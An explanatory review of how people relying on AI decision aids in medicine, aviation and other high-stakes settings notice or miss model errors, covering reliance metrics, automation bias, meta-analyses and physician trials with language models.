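# How people working with AI systems notice and anticipate model errors in high-stakes decisions

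## Who decides, what the model supplies, and the two ways of relying wrongly

In AI-assisted decision-making, a model supplies a finding, a score or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. Doctors work this way with diagnostic software, some judges with estimates of the risk that a defendant will offend again, child-welfare caseworkers with risk scores, and intelligence analysts with machine-written summaries. The models are sometimes wrong, and the institutions that use them generally count on the person to notice. In *Overreliance on AI*, a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) observed that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. Psychologists first studied how well people catch machine errors in control rooms and cockpits, and researchers now study this in hospitals, offices and conversations with chatbots.

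### A scan with the model's finding on it

In breast-cancer screening, for example, a radiologist looks through X-ray images of mostly healthy women and decides which of them to call back for more tests. Detection software can mark regions that look like tumours, and the radiologist sees the marks while reading the images. *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, describes software used this way as a concurrent assistant. AI is already part of routine screening in Germany, where *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied its use.

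When software marks something on a mammogram, the radiologist decides whether to act on the mark or dismiss it. The radiologist can also recall a woman over something the software did not mark, and is responsible for the result in every case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that researchers consistently assume the same division of labour, in which the AI advises and the person stays in control and bears responsibility for the final decision.

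Such a setting is high-stakes partly because of the harm a mistake can do. Cancers found between two screenings have higher mortality, and a false alarm puts a healthy woman through tests and worry. Slow feedback matters too, because people learn to spot errors partly by finding out that they made them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, used 39 months of follow-up to establish which readings had been right. By that standard, the first human reader had flagged 43.7% of the cancers and the software 54.1% (some of the rest were presumably not yet visible). A radiologist who overlooks a tumour may hear of it two years later, or not at all. Some decisions prevent feedback, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial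 and so never learns whether he would have turned up. In all these cases the decision is recorded under one person's name, whatever the software contributed.

The problem extends beyond medicine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to death. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts how the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators had gone along with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

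### Four outcomes and two rates

On any single case the model is right or wrong, and the person follows its output or rejects it.

| | Person follows the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which requires telling them apart. A person can avoid under-reliance by following every output, or over-reliance by rejecting every output, but neither approach involves any judgement about the model.

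A person can reject a wrong output and still make the wrong decision. A doctor may see that the model's diagnosis of psoriasis is a mistake, but write "eczema" when the patient has ringworm. The correction rate is therefore the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person replaces with the right answer. The wrongful override rate is the share of the model's right outputs that the person replaces with a wrong answer. Distrusting every output tends to raise both rates, so it is hard to judge how well someone relies on the model from either one alone.

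Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran an experiment that puts figures on this. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer, with cited sources, from an assistant called CORA. CORA runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and writes its answers in ordinary prose. Over 736 decisions the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They put 110 wrong answers right and turned 23 right answers wrong; 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Adding and subtracting the paper's counts sorts the same decisions by whether CORA was right:

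| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CORA right** | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| **CORA wrong** | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The correction rate was 31 of 92, about 34%, and the wrongful override rate was 67 of 644, about 10%. In nearly all of those 67 cases, the physician stuck to a wrong first answer. If the physicians had accepted every model answer, they would have been right 644 times instead of 608.

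Chanda and colleagues report a higher rate of resistance to wrong advice, 64.6%, because they count only the 48 cases in which the physician was right before CORA gave a wrong answer. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them. In the other 44 cases of wrong advice, the physician was also wrong at the start, and none ended in a right answer. The narrower figure better measures how wrong advice affects a correct initial judgement, but a hospital that wants to know how many of a model's errors people correct needs the rate across all 92 cases.

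Researchers have not settled on one way to measure reliance. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed judged it from final decisions alone, and ten used measures that depend on the person's first answer. Final decisions alone can be misleading because a person who ends up agreeing with the model may have reached the same conclusion independently. The meaning of *over-reliance* also varies with the measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term only for people who start with the right answer and then switch when the advice is wrong. By that definition, the physicians in the CORA experiment over-relied 17 times, compared with as many as 61 under the broader definition based on final decisions alone. Raees and Papangelis also caution that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI.

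The clinical reports also give rates of harm per assessment, which fall when the model improves even if nobody checks any more carefully. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a randomised trial with pathologists, counted 12 observations out of 5,264 in which adopting a wrong prediction did harm. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the 120 in which the model's displayed prediction was wrong and this harm was possible. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also uses all assessments as the denominator. Its medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse, and the reported rate of about 7% is those 38 divided by 560.

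### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help when the situation is uncertain, while reliance is what a person does with the system's output. A questionnaire can measure trust, but judging whether reliance was appropriate requires comparing people's decisions with the right answers.

Trust and reliance often move together, but not reliably. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whether or not they trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students rated human experts as more knowledgeable but consulted them little. They relied heavily on AI systems, which they trusted less, because the AI was socially easier to approach. A qualitative study like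 this cannot show how common the pattern is, but it is enough to show that a staff survey about trust is a poor substitute for counting errors.

### From control rooms to cockpits

This worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in automated process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. She called the monitor's task impossible. A computer may weigh more factors, and decide faster, than a person can follow, so the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator could base that judgement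 on.

Her other points concern how monitoring affects the operator. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill fades without use, and working knowledge of a process develops only through practice and feedback. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than average from people who have had less practice. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The radiologist has an advantage over the plant operator because she still reads every image herself, though she may lose it if she hands over much of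 the reading.

In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined the bias by two kinds of error, both arising when people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An error of omission is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. An error of commission is following the aid's wrong advice without checking other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. Some pilots in the 1998 study "remembered" supporting cues that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked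 more and erred less, but the researchers' attempt to vary accountability made no significant difference.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students on simulated flights. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the other half watched the gauges and the map without it. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, despite knowing that the gauges and the map were always accurate. They still did better across all the events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for students without the aid.

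Low trust in the aid did not protect the students from these errors. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. In a further experiment, Skitka found that two-person crews made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone.

Later writers have disagreed about whether automation bias is a mental shortcut that saves effort or comes from crediting the machine with more ability than it has. Jovchevski and colleagues use this disagreement to distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available. A doctor who follows a wrong output when no available evidence contradicts it has over-relied but has not shown automation bias, and telling her to be more vigilant would not help. The opposite tendency,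 algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice from a model that they would accept from a person.

### What changes when the model writes prose

A person can accept or reject a mark on a scan or a cockpit directive, but much of what language models produce doesn't allow such a simple choice. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between two options. An older system would recommend one, whereas a language model may argue for both, decline to choose, or recommend one with varying confidence. If the user accepts the model's argument for one option but picks the other, it is hard to say whether she relied on the model.

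Partly correct outputs raise a similar problem. Suppose a doctor signs a machine-drafted discharge letter in which nineteen statements are true and one drug dose is wrong. The letter as a whole does not fit properly into any cell of the fourfold table. If each statement is counted separately, the doctor relied appropriately on nineteen and over-relied on the wrong dose, which is what harms the patient. Factual documents should probably be assessed statement by statement, though this is laborious.

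Language models can state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts, which removes a warning sign for readers. This misleads skilled professionals too, such as the lawyers Ibrahim and colleagues cite, who submitted a court brief containing six non-existent cases. Open-ended text also comes without a list of alternatives. A physician answering a multiple-choice question can check the other options, but the reader of a free-text diagnosis has to think of them unprompted. Summaries can lead to the same error of omission as in the cockpit, but the missing information is harder to notice. Skitka's students had the gauges in front of them when the aid failed to report an event, whereas an analyst whose summary leaves out a crucial report has no sign of the omission unless she goes back to the originals.

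Conversation also makes it harder to separate a person's own answer from the model's advice. The usual experiment records the person's answer, shows the advice, and records the answer again. In a long exchange, the model's early suggestions can shape the person's later questions, so there is no independent first answer to compare with. For open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes. They call it over-reliance when a person relies on the model and does not achieve the desired result. This helps where nobody can write an answer key, but it also counts someone who followed sound advice and had bad luck as over-reliant. The fourfold table still works for decisions that have a right answer, and most measurements of reliance on language models come from such tasks. The few studies that Ibrahim and colleagues found had mostly asked people to judge whether factual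 statements were true or false, which is much simpler than checking a discharge letter.

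## Working out whether a person and a model will do better together

For decisions that have a right answer, the model's accuracy, the person's correction rate and their wrongful override rate together determine how accurate the pair will be. A person who catches a good share of the model's errors can still make the results worse by overriding too many of its correct answers.

### How good the person has to be

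Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the model was right and the person did not spoil its answer, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *w*) of all cases, or the model was wrong and the person put it right, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*c*. Adding them gives the accuracy of the pair:

> team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

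A person who followed every output would simply match the model, with accuracy *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*, so the person improves on the model only if

> (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

In other words, the person must correct more wrong outputs than he or she spoils right ones.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the person working with it corrects 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 8% of its right outputs. In 1,000 cases, the person fixes 40 of the model's 100 errors but spoils 72 of its 900 right outputs. The pair is right 86.8% of the time, so the model would have done better alone, even though the person is five times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one.

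With these figures, the break-even wrongful override rate is (1 − *a*)*c*/*a*, or 4.4%. If the model's accuracy rises to 98% and the person still corrects 40% of its errors, the break-even rate falls to 0.8%. In 1,000 cases, the model then makes 20 errors and the person fixes eight, so wrongly overriding eight of the 980 correct outputs cancels the gain. For the person and model together to do better than the model alone, *c* must be more than nine times *w* when the model is 90% accurate, and more than 49 times *w* when it is 98% accurate.

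The dermatology experiment with the CORA assistant fits this pattern. CORA was right in 87.5% of cases and the physicians corrected about 34% of its errors, so they would have done better than CORA alone only if their wrongful override rate had been below 4.8%. Their actual rate was about 10%.

The two rates depend on the cases, the model and how the software presents the model's output, so a hospital that measured them with last year's model can't assume they hold for this year's. A better model's remaining errors may well be the ones that people also find hard, in which case *c* falls as *a* rises. The formula compares the pair only with the model. If the person in the example is right 80% of the time working alone, the pair's 86.8% is augmentation but not complementarity.

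### When one error is worse than another

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Take the same person and model, working in a clinic where tumours are common. Suppose that the 40 errors the person fixes are all tumours that the model missed, and that the 72 right outputs the person spoils are all healthy patients sent for needless tests. The person has added 32 errors per 1,000 cases, but has also found 40 tumours. Let *H*₁ be the harm of each error the person removes and *H*₂ the harm of each error the person introduces. The condition becomes

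> (1 − *a*)*c* × *H*₁ > *aw* × *H*₂

Including the person is now worthwhile if a missed tumour does more than 1.8 times the harm of a needless test (72 divided by 40). Most people would put the ratio far higher.

The comparison can also reverse in the other direction. Suppose a more cautious colleague also corrects 40% of the model's errors but wrongly overrides only 2% of its right outputs. Accuracy rises to 92.2%, better than the model alone. But if the 40 corrected errors were all false alarms, and the 18 wrong overrides were all tumours that the model had marked, the colleague does net harm if a missed tumour is more than 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

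Real overrides include both misses and false alarms, so the practical method is to count the change in each separately and then weigh one against the other. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour. Using a single accuracy figure means counting a false alarm and a missed tumour as equally bad.

### Why following the model more is not the same as deciding better

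It is much easier to record how often staff follow a model than to find out whether they were right to. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) explains formally why knowing how often people follow a model tells you so little about whether they should have. It considers decisions with only two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer.

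In their example, a model makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations, all ten decisions are correct. If the person rejects three correct recommendations instead, only four decisions are correct. Final accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% depending on which seven recommendations the person follows, although the rate of following is always 70%.

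Whether a person and a model do better together depends on whether the person can tell the model's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Suppose a model choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, and a person who can't tell the difference follows 70% of its recommendations at random. On average, they will follow 70% of the right recommendations and reject 30% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 58% (49% plus 9%). As long as the model does better than chance, rejecting recommendations at random lowers expected accuracy, so a person who can't spot errors should follow every recommendation.

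Schoeffer and colleagues also show that a person who follows less than a fraction 2*a* − 1 of a model's recommendations, where *a* is the model's accuracy, cannot beat the model with their joint decisions, however perceptive the person is. For a model that is 90% accurate, the threshold is 80%, because anyone who rejects more than 20% of its recommendations must override more right ones than there are wrong ones to fix. They define complementarity as beating the model, and their general condition for it is that correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, which is the same condition as the inequality above.

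They define over-reliance as following the model more often than it is right, and under-reliance as following it less often. By that definition, someone who follows 70% of the recommendations of a 70% accurate model does neither, even if every rejection was a mistake. Judged case by case, that person would over-rely three times in every ten decisions, by following wrong recommendations, and under-rely three times, by rejecting correct ones.

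The distinction matters most when an institution tries to improve decisions, for example by adding explanations to the model's output. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two such changes for people who follow a random half of a 70% accurate model's recommendations and are right half the time. After the first change, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. After the second, they follow 90%, and all the recommendations they reject are correct. Accuracy rises to 60% both times. In a trial that measured only accuracy, the two changes would look equally good, though the first taught people to recognise correct recommendations and the second only made them more compliant.

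The framework has been applied to an earlier experiment on explanations, in which people followed about 86% of the recommendations of a model that was right about 68% of the time. Although they followed the model more often than it was right, most of the recommendations they rejected were correct. Wrongful overrides made up 10.0% of all decisions, and correct overrides made up 4.1%. If they had rejected more recommendations with the same accuracy, their overall accuracy would have fallen further.

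Small trials can also show complementarity by luck. In the ten-decision example, a person who rejects three recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating the model. Even over 100 decisions, a person who follows 95% of a 60% accurate model's recommendations, and cannot tell which are correct, will beat the model about 31% of the time.

### What 106 experiments found

The formula gives the conditions under which a person adds something. To find out how often those conditions hold, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. The measure is Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference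 between two averages in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where the person was the stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was the stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
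| … in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people did better with the AI than alone (augmentation), but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Pairs that outperformed both partners (complementarity) were uncommon. The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When the AI was stronger, people did much better with it than alone (*g* = 0.74), but the pair still did worse than the AI alone.

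One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows the contrast between tasks while keeping the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. To lift accuracy from 73% to 90%, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits these results. If it holds, organisations that bring in a model because it outperforms their staff will tend to have staff who are worse at judging when to trust it.

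Neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well the pair did, and the researchers advise their colleagues to pay less attention to both. That advice may go too far, because the finding comes from comparing studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and it averages good explanations with poor ones. It is a reason to expect little from adding an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a particular display works.

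The heterogeneity statistic, *I*², was 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The factors that the researchers examined explain only some of this variation, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one hospital. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, and only about 10%, 34 in all, came from creative tasks such as writing. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain in creative tasks was not. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The participants ranged from doctors to crowd workers, and the tasks that researchers chose to study may differ from those that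 workplaces need done.

Publication bias is a less likely explanation, since journals would presumably favour studies in which the combination succeeded. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development re-analysed the same 74 studies and raised a more serious objection. They argue that the average result was poor because experiments paid too little attention to human learning. If they are right, the meta-analysis underestimates what people could do with a model they had come to know. But many high-stakes jobs are poor places to learn because feedback is slow or missing.

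### Physicians with language models

The meta-analysis covers experiments only up to June 2023, so most evidence on physicians using language models comes from later trials. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early one, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half had a language model as well as their usual reference sources. They scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

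Goh's team thought that physicians' lack of skill in prompting the model might explain the poor result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore set up GPT-4 to behave more like a colleague. It gave its own diagnoses and set out where they agreed and disagreed with the physician's. This worked better in a test of 70 physicians that used the same scoring method. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract, but 87% in its results section. Neither group that saw the AI's opinion differed significantly from the AI alone, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers, so it is weak evidence that they performed equally well.

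*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases than the earlier trials. Ninety-seven participants, mostly kidney specialists, gave free-text diagnoses, and an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among their top three. The gap between a person working with the model and the model alone was wider than in those trials.

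| Trial | What the score measures | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Points for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians alone |
| Everett and colleagues | Points for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA) | Right multiple-choice answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis in the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

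In all four trials the model alone scored highest, and in three the physicians did clearly better with it than without it. This is consistent with the meta-analysis's findings for cases where the AI outperforms the person.

In the nephrology trial, physicians lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice from GPT-5 than by accepting bad advice. In 178 cases, a physician started with a wrong answer and then saw a right suggestion from the model. The physician ended up with the right answer in 85 of these cases and a wrong one in the other 93. Only one of 69 answers that were right at the start turned wrong after a wrong suggestion. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who also tended to give a model's advice too little weight.

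Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. The group that saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without a model, but GPT-4 alone outperformed every group. With that format, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases. The radiologists followed its right diagnoses at least 91% of the time and rejected about 70% of its wrong ones. According to the formula, the pair could have scored below 80% only if the radiologists replaced fewer than about 37% of the wrong diagnoses with the right one. So when they rejected a wrong diagnosis, they must often have given another wrong one.

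The measured benefit depends on how a trial assesses the person alone. In the nephrology trial, physicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, while physicians who never got one were right 37.2% of the time. The gain from AI is 32 percentage points when measured against the AI group's own first answers, but 20 when measured against the other group. People may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. Everett and colleagues took their figure for conventional resources from first answers given by physicians who were about to consult the AI, so their gain may also be somewhat inflated.

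Reviews of the wider clinical literature agree on the general picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely achieves full complementarity. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, appears more favourable because most of the studies reported benefits. But they defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a pair that does better than the clinician alone may still do worse than the model alone.

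Complementarity is still possible in diagnosis because people and models make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which combining the judgements of several people and several models gave the most reliable diagnoses. This differs from one physician deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and the research used only written cases.

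### Reasons to keep a person that accuracy leaves out

The usual argument against removing physicians on the basis of these trials is that accuracy on test cases is only one consideration. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and that an AI may not share the values of the people it serves. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, since regulators require human oversight. The medical information service epocrates, reporting on a paper that compares AI alone with physicians using AI, notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human and that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. Where the model is not allowed to decide alone, the right test is whether it improves physicians' performance, and an increase from 37% to 57%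 is a success by that test.

The model's lead also may not hold outside the trials. A written case presents selected facts about a patient with a single diagnosis, whereas in a clinic someone has to work out which facts to collect. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Most of these studies predate the newest models, so the figure may already be too low. Better decisions do not guarantee healthier patients either. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

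These are good reasons to keep a physician involved, but only the safety argument depends on errors. The inequality that includes harms applies to it, so the person has to prevent more harm than they add. A legal duty to decide does not give anyone the ability to notice a wrong output. Poor override figures don't refute the view that a person should answer to the patient, or that people ought not to be judged by a machine. Involving a physician did, however, lower diagnostic accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on the nephrology cases.

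## How people notice a wrong output, and why they miss it

A person may suspect an error because the output conflicts with a judgement they had already formed, contradicts itself, or conflicts with evidence from elsewhere, or because they recognise a kind of case that the model often gets wrong. A correction rate does not show which of these reasons led people to notice the model's errors.

### A conflict with one's own judgement

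Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with a model's help. Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant first answered 16 cases alone, then went through the same cases in a different order with the model's prediction and an explanation of it. The model was wrong in six of the 16 because the researchers had picked extra errors to study.

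Participants with a strong opinion of their own tended to discount the model. One of them knew that some truck drivers earn well and decided to "ignore the AI prediction". Participants with only a weak opinion looked in the explanation for a reason to doubt the model, and tended to defer to it if they found none. Adding up the paper's counts for the cases in which the model was wrong shows how much an independent judgement helped:

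| The person's answer when working alone | Cases | Right in the end, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 37 (54%) |
| Wrong | 87 | 13 (15%) |

The correction rate was 32% (50 of 156), close to the 34% in the dermatology experiment with CORA. People who could solve a case alone were much more likely to correct the model, but they still gave up a right answer nearly half the time. The participants were mostly engineers and researchers, many with expertise in machine learning, and having to think aloud probably made them more careful than usual.

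To notice an error this way, a person needs enough knowledge to reach an answer and enough confidence to keep it. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare caseworkers in which less experienced staff followed the algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff tended to do further screening themselves.

In a 2023 experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues tested how far experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. In 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral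 aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported a similar experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | … when it was wrong | False-alarm brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | … with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
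| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but only the very experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected, and their figure comes from 30 readings, presumably by three people. The mammogram experiment compares cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the same images the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion. A product that is wrong in 30% of cases would also be unusually bad. Even so, the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, so they are not a dependable safeguard.

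### Contradictions inside and outside the output

A reader can sometimes catch an error without knowing the answer, because the output contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. The participants took inconsistencies as a sign that the answer was unreliable, and looked for sources to verify it. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with responses prepared in advance, varying whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

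In one experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Catching a contradiction takes little knowledge of the subject, but the reader has to read closely and remember what came earlier. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so even a careful reader of the other nine would have needed another way to find the mistake. Because the contradictions occurred naturally, those three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

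Sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers. They increased reliance on right ones, but less than explanations did. To catch an error using evidence from outside the model, a person needs access to that evidence, time to consult it and enough knowledge to interpret it. A physician can examine the patient again, and an analyst can open the original reports. The links that a language model supplies are a weaker check because some are inaccurate or invented, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people rarely clicked on them. Access to evidence is not enough, since Skitka's students followed the aid when their own gauges contradicted it.

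### Recognising a kind of case that the model gets wrong

Some participants in the think-aloud study rejected predictions because of their general beliefs about models. For example, they discounted a prediction that seemed to depend on someone's gender, or doubted that the model could handle a biography in an unusual format. Most of these participants had experience with machine learning.

For half of the decisions in that study, participants also had direct evidence of where the model failed. Alongside the prediction, they saw two similar past cases, each with the model's prediction and the right answer. When the model was wrong on the current case, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 cases if it had also been wrong on both similar ones, in five of 22 if it had been wrong on one, and in only nine of 33 if it had been right on both. In eight of those 23 cases, the participant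 had also been wrong when working alone, and in seven of the eight they still ended with the right answer. Knowing where a model tends to fail can therefore sometimes let a person reject a wrong output, and even find the right answer, in a case they can't solve alone.

The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues treat their statistics as exploratory. The signal was also unusually clean, because whenever the model had been wrong on both similar cases, it was wrong on the current one too. In ordinary work, a person would have to build this mental model from experience, which requires finding out when the AI was wrong. They would also have to revise it whenever the developer changed the AI, but they could then anticipate an error before reading the output.

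### Anchoring on the answer shown

Even a person who is able to spot an error may fail to, and one reason is that the model's answer influences the judgement they would need to compare it with. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes anchoring bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. For numerical estimates, researchers measure it by how far people move towards advice:

> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

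If a pathologist estimates that tumour cells make up 20% of a sample, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%, she has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, because she moved halfway towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave AI advice a weight of about 0.54. In its own experiment, 28 pathology experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and the AI's estimate had more weight when they were short of time.

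Moving halfway toward the advice is sensible if the advice is as good as your own estimate and independent of it. It does harm when people give wrong advice the same weight as right advice. If the true figure in the example is 20%, the pathologist has abandoned a correct answer.

People who see the model's answer first may not have formed a judgement of their own. One participant in the think-aloud study saw the model predict "professor" for a biography full of medical words, decided that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the prediction. Whether or not the prediction was right, it had changed how the participant read the evidence. This is why some people propose forming a judgement before seeing the output.

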